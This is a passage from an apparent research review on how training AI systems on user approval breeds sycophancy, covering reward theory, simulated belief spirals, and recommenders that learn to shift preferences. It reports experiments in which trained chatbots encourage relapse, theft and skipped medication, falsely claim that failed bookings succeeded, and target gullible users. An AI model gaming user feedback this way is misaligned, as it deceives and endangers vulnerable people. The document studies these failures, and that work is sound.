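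Beyond that limit the direction can reverse, because e^(β·r) gives more and more weight to rare replies with very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which light optimization favours agreement and heavy optimization favours correction. The opposite case is more worrying, because a developer who checked for sycophancy early in training would be reassured. Suppose 30% of replies agree with the user before optimization. Every correction gets a reward of 1, while agreeing replies get 0, except for one in twenty that is especially warm and fluent and gets 5. Agreement then falls slightly to 29% at β = 0.5, but rises to 57% at β = 1.

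### When only a few users reward agreement

The formula gives the best policy for each prompt separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 2% of prompts carry the one-point reward gap, and that agreement and correction earn equal reward on the rest. At β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 54% for the users who write those prompts and stays at 30% for everyone else. The population average rises by about half a percentage point, which anyone watching only the average could mistake for noise.

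Suppose instead that the model could not tell the 2% from the rest. It would have to use one policy for everybody, agreement would earn 0.02 on average, and every user's rate would rise to about 30.4%. Average agreement would be almost the same as when the model can tell them apart, but nobody would notice a difference, whereas in the other case a small group gets a much more sycophantic assistant. If the model could tell them apart and agreement lowered the score by a tenth of a point on the other 98% of prompts, overall agreement would even fall by about 1.5 percentage points, while the small group's rate would still rise to 54%.

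A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it only approximates this optimum. It can treat a user differently only if something in the conversation distinguishes her from other users. Williams and colleagues used simulated user feedback to test whether trained models learn to make such distinctions.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Optimization only amplifies an existing reward gap, so when a reward model learns from human comparisons, the gap has to come from the people who make them. The gap depends only on comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Let B be the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, averaged over the pairs of this kind that the base model would produce. Theorem 4 shows that if raters' choices fit the reward model's formula exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data, agreement gets a higher average reward exactly when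 B is positive. The proof shows that the average reward gap equals B, so the one-point gap in the muscle example corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing reply about 73% of the time. A 60% preference gives a gap of about 0.4.

B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. For example, nine in ten agreeing replies might beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so plainly wrong that it loses 99% of the time. Agreement would then win 54% of comparisons, but the lopsided losses would pull B slightly below zero.

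Real preferences seldom fit the formula exactly, and Theorem 5 allows for this. If ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on the mixed pairs, and the true and predicted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ, the reward gap is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

When probabilities are between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points lowers B by 0.22, so a steady 60% preference for agreement still guarantees a positive gap. An average error of four points lowers B by 0.44, which is enough to remove that guarantee.

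B can be positive both for a user who holds a view and for a user who holds the opposite view, so the bias has no fixed political or factual direction. Balancing the training data between the two sides of a dispute therefore wouldn't remove it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may find a supportive answer kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the user's mistake and favour the reply that matches their own view. If shared mistakes contribute much to the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as always happens with user approval. The paper conjectures that training on these ratings produces more sycophantic models than training with independent raters. The conjecture seems almost obvious in the woman's case, since no rater is more likely to hold her view of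 her brother than she is, but the paper doesn't test it.

### Measured reward gaps

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N replies and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. If U(y) is the share of the base model's replies that score no higher than y, Theorem 3 gives the change in sycophancy as N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), so a larger N favours traits that are common among the top-scoring replies. In the muscle example, the system returns an agreeing reply whenever at least one of the N replies agrees. That happens 51% of the time with two replies and 76% with four, the same rate as training at β = 2.

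To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The supportive replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

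The researchers then ran best-of-N selection with a separate language model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

On most prompts the reward favoured correction, so the experiments do not support a claim that preference training always makes models more sycophantic. The best-of-N result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the replies, though the replies came from different models. The paper acknowledges that the supportive instruction may have changed the tone of the replies, so some of the gap could reflect a preference for encouragement or confidence. The data are also imperfect, since one of the example prompts asks for the model's favourite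 colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief.

### A penalty on agreement

If the reward gap causes the increase, subtracting it should prevent the increase. Theorem 6 identifies the smallest correction that does so. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model, it finds the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, with closeness measured by KL divergence, the same quantity that keeps the trained model near its starting point. Training reaches that policy if agreeing replies lose a penalty of

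λ(x) = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)).

In the muscle example, λ is exactly 1, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to the base model's 30%. The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the base model already had. Rewards still matter within each group, so training still favors a clear correction over a clumsy one.

Computing a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the penalties may not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also derives a single λ that holds average agreement at the base level. The 2% example shows a weakness of using a single λ. If all the prompts in that example express false beliefs, a λ of about 0.02 is enough to restore the average to 30%, but the small group's rate only falls from 54% to 53%.

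Either version needs a detector that recognizes agreement during training, including agreement by hint or omission. If the detector is faulty, optimizing against it rewards replies that exploit its faults. The paper proves that its correction is minimal but does not test it. It cites work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), some of the model components behind sycophancy also help models usefully revise answers in response to what a user says, so suppressing sycophancy risks weakening that ability.

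The penalty applies only when someone has established that the user's belief is false. A developer can therefore use it for beliefs about muscle and fat, but not for the woman's question about whether she still owes her brother anything.

### What selective agreement does to a careful reasoner

An agreeable reply has less influence on a user who recognizes it as sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sycophantic chatbot could still mislead a simulated user who makes no reasoning errors. This user is Bayesian, meaning she revises the odds she gives a claim by comparing how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

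The user is unsure whether vaccines are safe and starts with a 50% belief that they are. In each round she states a view, chosen at random with probability equal to her current belief in it. The bot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. An impartial bot picks at random, while a sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the view she has just stated, and may invent it. The sycophancy rate is the probability that the bot is sycophantic in a given round. The user assumes every report is an honest random pick, so each one multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are safe by 1.5.

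Vaccines are safe in the simulation, and a catastrophic spiral means that the user becomes at least 99% confident they are unsafe within 100 rounds. The user reaches that confidence after seeing twelve more misleading reports than correct ones. With these settings and an impartial bot, the chance of a spiral is below 0.8%. With a bot that is always sycophantic and can invent evidence, half of the 10,000 simulated users ended up in a spiral, because the bot built on whatever each user had said first.

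A bot that reports only true evidence can still mislead a user. Suppose it is sycophantic in every round. If she says vaccines are dangerous, it can find a true report that seems to support her unless both pieces of evidence point the other way, so under these parameters she hears something misleading 64% of the time. If she says they are safe, she hears something misleading only when both pieces mislead, which happens 16% of the time. At 50% confidence, these rates average to 40%, the same as with an impartial bot. But if chance raises her confidence in the false view above about 71%, more than half of what she hears is misleading, and her belief tends to drift further from the truth even though every report is accurate.

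This tipping point exists only if the sycophancy rate is above roughly 42%. Below that, her belief always drifts towards the truth on average, but more slowly when she leans the wrong way, so a run of bad luck can more easily push her further from it. That fits the simulations, in which a sycophancy rate of just 10% produced significantly more spirals than an impartial bot did, even when the sycophantic bot reported only facts. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes the charts for factual bots as rising much more gradually than those for bots that invent evidence.

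*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models how the log-odds a user assigns to a false view change over time. Her tendency to return to her baseline competes with feedback from the assistant. The strength of that feedback, a, is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes her and how much she likes to hear it. If she has no initial lean and switches between the two views at rate r, her belief settles at 50% while a is below 2r. Above that threshold, 50% becomes unstable and she moves towards one view. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, she ends up about 90% sure of one view or the other. Strong enough outside evidence can bring her back. The threshold follows from equations that Ghosh and colleagues chose for tractability and did not fit to real users, so it illustrates how lock-in could happen but not how much flattery causes it.

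### Warning the user

The user in the basic simulation is not entirely ideal, because she wrongly believes that the bot is impartial. Her arithmetic is perfect, but anyone can be misled by a source they wrongly trust. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports and is unsure only how often the bot is sycophantic. She estimates the sycophancy rate and the truth about vaccines together.

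The warning helps a lot. A very sycophantic bot's reports keep matching what the user has just said, so she learns to discount them. Spirals still occurred more often than with an impartial bot at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50%, then became rarer from 60% upwards. The factual bot did more damage to this user than the one that invents evidence, probably because selection among true reports is harder to detect.

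However, her extra risk must be small. A Bayesian who starts at even odds and has a correct model of the bot can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. This limit applies to Bayesian updating in general, and it weakens the claim in the paper's title. Chandra and colleagues agree that the two remedies together can make the increase small, but reply that a small increase matters when a billion people use a product. That is right, though most of the danger in their model comes from misplaced trust.

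### Surer without being better informed

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses a different kind of sycophant, one that generates examples as if the user's stated hypothesis were true. Suppose a user gives hypothesis A a 70% chance and B 30%, and a certain observation is 60% likely if A is true and 40% likely if B is true. She names A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the bot generates an example from the hypothesis she names. If she sees the observation, her belief in A rises to about 78%, and if she doesn't, it falls to about 61%. Weighted by how often each happens, her average belief in A is still 70%.

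The same holds in every later round, so the average belief across many such users stays the same. Yet each user grows more certain, and in the long run about 70% become sure of A and 30% sure of B, regardless of which is true. Kanwal and Tran's distance measure compares average states, so it would show no influence here.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had three rounds to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Some participants received new sequences from an unmodified GPT-5.1 chatbot, some from a version that chose sequences to fit their guess, and others saw random even numbers. The rate of finding the rule was 29.5% with random sequences and 5.9% with the unmodified chatbot. On a 100-point scale, confidence fell by 57 points with random sequences and rose by 5 points with the unmodified chatbot. That rise was statistically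 equivalent to the 10-point rise with the version that fitted sequences to guesses.

More people dropped out of the random group than out of any other, and the task was short, with nothing at stake for participants. The experiment also cannot show why the unmodified chatbot behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths list training on human ratings as one possible cause, but a chatbot might also treat a stated guess as a request for supporting examples.

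### What the models leave out

Both kinds of simulated bot respond only to the user's latest statement. A real chatbot's input also includes its own earlier replies, which may matter more. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed about 390,000 messages from 19 people, most of them recruited through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other predicted delusional messages better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the person. The person's messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on the person was weaker but lasted longer. The largest effect over time was that of the chatbot's delusional messages on its own later ones. The analysis shows which messages tend to precede which, and Mehta and colleagues state that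 this does not prove cause. Because most participants came from a support group, it also can't show how common the pattern is.

Neither Shapira's model nor Chandra's includes the training loop. Shapira's raters never change, and Chandra's bot keeps a fixed sycophancy rate however the user reacts. The two models are easy to combine on paper. In an invented example, an undecided user prefers agreement in 60% of comparisons and a convinced user in 80%. Starting from a base rate of 30% at β = 1, training on the undecided user's ratings raises agreement to 39%, and training on the convinced user's ratings raises it to 63%. If convincing users does change their ratings this way, which is untested, a chatbot that convinces people would receive ratings that make its successor more agreeable.

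Developers may not be able to correct for this from behaviour alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how they seem to turn out. If an option works 40% of the time but she mistakes half its failures for successes, she behaves exactly like an unbiased user for whom it works 70% of the time. The paper proves that a system cannot distinguish the two users by observing their choices, however many it observes. When the bias depends on what she already believes, a system can expose it by deliberately making her preferred option fail several times in a row, but most companies would not want to do that to a customer.

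The largest omission is values. Theorem 1 holds for any behaviour one can flag, so g could mark replies that urge the woman to cut off her brother. The covariance would then show whether training makes those replies more common, but not how they affect her. In Chandra's model, the user changes only the probability she gives to a fact, and the paper says that it covers belief formation and not, for example, withdrawal from friends. Such a model cannot represent a value shift, such as the woman coming to think that relatives owe each other nothing, because Bayes' rule revises only beliefs that evidence can bear on.

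## Simulated recommender systems that learn to change preferences

In simulations of sycophantic chatbots, users' beliefs change but their preferences stay fixed. Older research on recommender systems, the software that picks which articles, posts or videos a platform shows each person, simulates users whose preferences also change. These users are easier to simulate than chatbot users, because a short list of numbers can represent their tastes and they respond only by clicking.

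### How a training method can reveal an incentive

A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so changes the data it receives.

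A recommender can cause this shift by changing users' interests or by driving some users away. Both can raise accuracy, but only the first changes anyone's preferences.

Whether a recommender learns to shift users' preferences depends partly on how it is trained. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden from a learner if a behaviour would improve its performance but the learner would not pick it up more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. The incentive to shift preferences is usually hidden from a system that learns only from the next click, because its training does not credit a recommendation for its effect on later clicks.

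The team tested this with a small game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that learns only from immediate reward should therefore defect, and under ordinary training the agents almost always did. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, agents often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards were unchanged and each agent still learned only from immediate reward.

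One cause is that selection is based on results over a longer period than any single agent considers. But cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so it is benefiting from its own earlier choice when selection happens.

Their simulated news recommender has ten types of user and ten types of article. Let W(x, y) be the interest of user type x in topic y, and g(x) the loyalty of that type, which determines how often its members visit. When the recommender puts topic y at the top of the page for a user of type x, the simulation makes two updates:

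g(x) → g(x) + 0.03 · W(x, y)

W(x, y) → W(x, y) + 0.003, followed by a rescaling of all of x's interests.

In the simulation, users return more often when they like the top article, and their interest in its topic grows whether they liked it or not. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Across 20 trials, adding population-based training made it accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, users changed less with population-based training than with ordinary training if accuracy was below about 60%, and more if it was above that. This suggests that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive to change users' interests.

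One remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked in the small tests but not for the news recommender, where the users in different copies had diverged.

A company could reveal the same kind of incentive in a chatbot by training each version on ratings of single replies and then keeping the version that brings back the most users.

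### Polarizing users and then pleasing them

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a recommender that, unlike the news recommender, can plan. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable when a recommender can increase its long-run reward by affecting the user's hidden preferences. A trained recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

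Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender earns one point per click, and this rule never changes, whereas in a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) the person's own reward function changes. They argue that several proposed remedies for systems that tamper with their reward function therefore fail for the recommender. Those remedies require that users' hidden preferences not affect what the system observes next, but a recommender that observes nothing about what users like cannot learn what to recommend.

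In the simulation, the recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a separate probability of clicking on posts from each type of source. The "strong left" user starts at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for each of the others. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises on average, up to a maximum of 75%. Left-wing posts likewise make right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing posts. Centrist users' probabilities don't change.

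Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong left user's 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post by 1.1 (an invented figure). Showing her 30 left-wing posts yields 12 clicks on average. Showing her seven right-wing posts first yields only 0.7 clicks, but it raises her chance of clicking left-wing posts to the maximum. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, then yield about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

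Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on. In the second quarter it showed mostly posts from the opposing side, and after that mostly posts from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on politically committed users it had not been trained on, and showed centrist posts to the centrist user.

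A crude alternative policy earned similar rewards. It showed random posts for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer that tampering was not necessary for good results, and they find it worrying that repeated training runs produced it anyway. However, ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, which would raise the strong left user's click probability to 53% under the invented figure above. The crude policy therefore polarizes users too, though it isn't designed to, and this weakens the comparison. A better comparison would follow their own definition and retrain the recommender on users who never change, for which the centrist is a partial substitute.

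### Estimating and penalizing a shift before deployment

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict, before a new recommender is released, how it would shift users' preferences. The prediction uses records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose.

Such records do not include preferences, so the method infers them from choices. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. A fixed formula, the choice model, converts those preferences into the probability that the user chooses each item on offer. Training adjusts the network so that the choices users actually made receive high probability.

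To test a new recommender, the method starts from a user's real history and lets the new system pick the next set of items. It draws a simulated choice from the network's prediction, adds that choice to the history and repeats. Averaging many simulated futures gives an estimate of how the new system would change her preferences. A variant first infers the user's initial preferences, then estimates how they would have developed if she had used the new system from the beginning.

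The penalty needs a standard for acceptable change. Carroll and colleagues used a user's initial preferences, u₀, and the preferences uₜʳⁿᵈ that she would have developed with a recommender that shows random content. They call the second path her natural preference shift. If xₜ is the item she picks at step t under the new system, and uₜ her preferences at that point, the distance from a standard uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the expected value of

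Σ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ).

The distance is large when the items suit the person the system has produced much better than the person she would otherwise be. Subtracting both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, leaves a reward at each step of

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) · xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ · xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ · xₜ·uₜʳⁿᵈ.

When both weights are one third, which matches the equal weighting in the experiments, the recommender is rewarded equally for satisfying the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had under the baseline, a random feed. This averages the real-time, initial and natural shifts rewards, so it can at best reduce each objective's known failures.

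The experiments represent each user's preferences as a point on a circle. The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory of chosen preferences, in which people drift towards tastes that they expect their surroundings to satisfy. Users started near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random when their preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees, and least random at 270, so engagement could be highest there. With a random feed, users drifted mostly towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained for long-run engagement drove them to the region around 270 degrees, and a short-sighted one pushed them the same way but less strongly.

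The table shows how much users valued what they picked, over a whole session, judged by three versions of their preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

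Without the penalty, the long-run recommender scored highest when its content was judged by users' current preferences, but slightly below zero when judged by their initial ones. The penalty reversed this, but engagement fell by about 30%, more than the "slightly lower" engagement Carroll and colleagues describe. The penalized systems' high overall scores are unsurprising because they were trained on the same sum of the three columns that makes up the score. The better evidence is that users' preferences stayed visibly closer to both standards.

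These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained a penalized long-run recommender only against the learned user model, it scored 15.52 in total on the simulated users, close to the 16.05 of the recommender in the table. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating bad recommenders. It estimated a total of 7.17 for an unpenalized one whose true total was 3.36, though it still ranked the systems correctly. It also predicted the drift under a random feed well, but this was a fairly easy test because half of its training histories came from a recommender that showed a random feed 80% of the time.

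### Preferences that move because someone wrote the rule

In these simulations, researchers can measure how a user's preferences change at every step and compare them with what they would have been under another system. Most chatbot experiments measure changes in the model's replies, so they don't show whether a user's preferences would have changed. The recommender studies link a training method to a change in preferences within one experiment, although the simulated user is represented by only a few numbers.

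The preferences that change in these simulations are still closer to tendencies to click than to values. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences they model describe momentary behaviour and do not capture what a person wants in the long term.

The researchers also wrote the rules for how preferences change, so the fact that preferences shifted is not itself a finding. Krueger and colleagues state that the shift occurs in their news environment "by construction". Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, and Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulation the polarization that their recommender exploits. Different rules could give different results. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025)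 extends models in which users always follow recommendations. It adds users who sometimes deliberately ignore them, drawing on a psychological theory that people return to a baseline opinion after a temporary change, which would make influence harder to sustain.

One reply is that nobody programmed the strategy the recommender learned. The code for the political simulation specifies how an opposing post affects a partisan, but it contains no instruction to identify partisans, provoke them and then satisfy them. Likewise, Krueger and colleagues compared two training methods under the same rule for how users change, so the rule alone cannot explain why one method produced more change. This is a good defence of the claim that learning systems will exploit such effects where they exist, but it isn't evidence that the effects exist.

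Another reply is to draw the simulation's rules for preference change from research on people. Krueger and colleagues based theirs on the finding that people tend to believe a claim more if they have seen it before, and Kasirzadeh and Evans cite studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) turns this approach into a general method. The method includes testing a model's predictions against data from a deployed recommender, which the paper did not do.

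Carroll and colleagues learn the rules of preference change from data. They note that the earlier work they know of assumed all of the preference dynamics, whereas their method assumes only the choice model. This is an improvement, but they tested the method on simulated users whose preferences follow an assumed rule, because no record of real users contains the true preferences needed to check the estimates.

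### Tests on real users since 2025

Field experiments offer some evidence that recommendations can change people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. For example, users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), which puts the sample at nearly 5,000 people.

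The changes therefore seem to outlast the feed that caused them, though Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on partisanship. The feed also had a lasting effect on which accounts people followed, so the changes may have persisted partly because people kept seeing posts from those accounts.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and manipulated the recommendations of nearly 9,000 people. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. But according to the Penn Computational Social Science Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, whereas interests in the simulated news environment change in tiny steps over hundreds of recommendations. In an earlier version of the study,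 *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

A lasting change in behaviour may not be a change in preference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social cause. Users' engagement was still different after the campaign ended, and the evidence suggests this was partly because the recommender had learned from their behaviour during the campaign and rearranged their feeds. A method that infers preferences from clicks could mistake this change in the feeds for a change in users' preferences, unless it fully accounts for what each feed offered.

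Repeated surveys avoid that problem by asking people directly. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes a dataset in which participants rated the same 52 items in seven surveys, two weeks apart. Such data could replace the random feed as an estimate of how preferences change on their own, although 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

The field results make it harder to dismiss preference change as an artefact of simulation, but the X and YouTube experiments do not show that an algorithm learned to shift preferences because doing so increased its reward. X's feed could have moved opinions as a by-product of showing popular posts. To test for user tampering, researchers would have to assign two similar groups of people to different recommenders, only one of which could learn from the delayed effects of its choices, and survey both groups repeatedly. Kasirzadeh and Evans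 note that experiments on real users would raise ethical questions, and recommend more realistic simulations as a next step.

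## Language models trained on simulated user feedback

The formal models had shown that training on user approval can reward feedback gaming. Williams and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would learn to do this, even after its developers had trained it to behave safely. They trained chatbots on ratings from a second language model that played the user, and compared the replies before and after this training. They used a language model because a chatbot's user, unlike the simulated users of recommenders, reads whole replies and reacts to what they say.

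### Iterated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A thumbs-up rates a single reply rather than comparing two, so the team used a form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only replies labelled good or bad. It makes the model more likely to give replies like the good ones and less likely to give replies like the bad ones.

In each round of training, the current chatbot held conversations with simulated users, and the rating model scored each of its messages. The top-scoring sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up, the lowest-scoring sixteenth counted as thumbs-down, and the team discarded the rest. Most runs sampled 160 opening situations per environment in each round, which gave ten conversations of each kind. One pass of KTO on these examples produced the chatbot for the next round. Training stopped when ratings levelled off, and the team then evaluated the version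 with the highest ratings, since a company would probably choose that one too.

KTO can find better replies only by sampling at random and seeing what scores well, but these small steps can add up to enough to overcome safety training. Suppose, for illustration, that replies vary along a bell curve in how strongly they encourage a user, and that ratings depend on nothing else. The top sixteenth then averages about two standard deviations above the mean. If each round moves the chatbot's average up by half that distance, or about one standard deviation, and the spread stays the same, then after five rounds its typical reply is so encouraging that the original chatbot would have matched it less than once in two million attempts.

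In three of the four environments, the rater was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team found it too unrealistic in the fourth and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini there. They instructed the rater to take the user's point of view and score the latest reply from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the rater gave to each. They used this indirect method because models were very bad at giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings as sparingly as real users do.

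The instructions also told the rater what the user wanted. In the overspending scenario, a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". Because the team wrote this incentive into the rater, the experiment cannot show that real users reward such replies. It can show how readily a safety-trained chatbot finds the rewarded behaviour and what form that behaviour takes.

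The main chatbot was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team repeated the experiments with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### What the chatbots learned

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four environments.

| Environment | What the user brings | Scenarios | Chatbot turns | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
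| Therapy-talk | A harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | 12 | 1 | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | 4 | 2 | To hide that the booking failed |
| Action-advice | Doubt about whether to try something harmful | 8 | 2 | To leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | A question that gives away her politics | 4 | 1 | To agree, however extreme the view |

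In therapy-talk, a chef who had quit heroin after an overdose wondered about taking a small hit, with a food critic coming that evening. The trained chatbot called it a great idea. A pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wrote that she might sell medication taken from work. The chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody would notice. Before training, Llama had behaved almost entirely appropriately, except in some action-advice cases.

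In booking-assistance, the booking tool always fails, and only the chatbot sees the error message. Users tend to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentions the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through. In one case it congratulated a couple on their anniversary table at a rooftop restaurant, although the error message included an instruction not to provide false information. It also learned to raise doubts about whether the user should book at all, or to keep asking for details as if the booking had not failed.

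Action-advice comes closest to the DR-MDPs of Carroll and colleagues, because the chatbot's first reply can change how the user rates the next one. Another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead after the first reply, and the simulation randomly draws the user's decision using that probability. Users who take the harmful action enjoy it, which can raise their later ratings. In one conversation, a transplant patient asked whether he could skip a dose of the drug that stops his body rejecting the organ. The trained chatbot replied that one missed dose probably wouldn't make a huge difference, and when he reported feeling liberated, it said it was delighted for him. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out so pleasantly.

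The chatbot often agreed with users' politics before training, and it did so more often afterward. When one user asked whether political change sometimes requires violence, the trained chatbot praised Stalin as an effective leader.

GPT-4o-mini judged most of these behaviours, while the count of harmful actions came directly from the simulation. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. They also became much more common in the Gemma models, including the largest, although the team had tuned the training less for those models. Training the models instead to imitate only the best conversations gave similar results but was slower and less reliable.

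Chatbots also behaved harmfully in scenarios that the team had held back from training, and sometimes in other environments. For instance, the chatbot trained on action-advice consistently lied about bookings, which it had never handled in training.

### When one user in fifty is gameable

Every simulated user in those experiments was gameable. That is a fair assumption for bookings, since no user can see the error message, but it is much less plausible for therapy-talk, where many people would rate a hard truth higher than encouragement to relapse. The team therefore ran therapy-talk with mixed populations, in which as few as 2% of users were gameable.

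The two kinds of user differed in how they rated replies and in the notes that preceded their messages. These notes, labelled as the chatbot's memory of the user, described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Shapira's formula implies this result for a model that can tell users apart.

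The team also gave the trained chatbot two cases that differed only in the user's character traits. In both, Mateo, who works in a restaurant kitchen, has shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife, and wants to control his temper. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for recognizing the harm and offered to help him find its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

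An obvious objection is that the notes came close to labelling the gameable users, whereas models aren't given descriptions of how gullible real users are. The team responded with four more versions, each with half of the users gameable.

- In the favourite-colour version, the notes did not mention gullibility, but gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. One wore a lucky red armband, another kept a blue stress ball at work. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and it picked up the harmful behaviour faster than in the original version.
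- In another version there were no notes, but the users' messages differed clearly. One person regretted lashing out at a physical therapist, while another asked whether it wouldn't feel good to yell at a colleague. Here, too, the chatbot learned faster.
- When the messages differed only subtly, the chatbot struggled to separate the groups from a single message but had no trouble with two exchanges.
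- When both groups sent identical opening messages, the chatbot could learn only from the user's response to its first reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.
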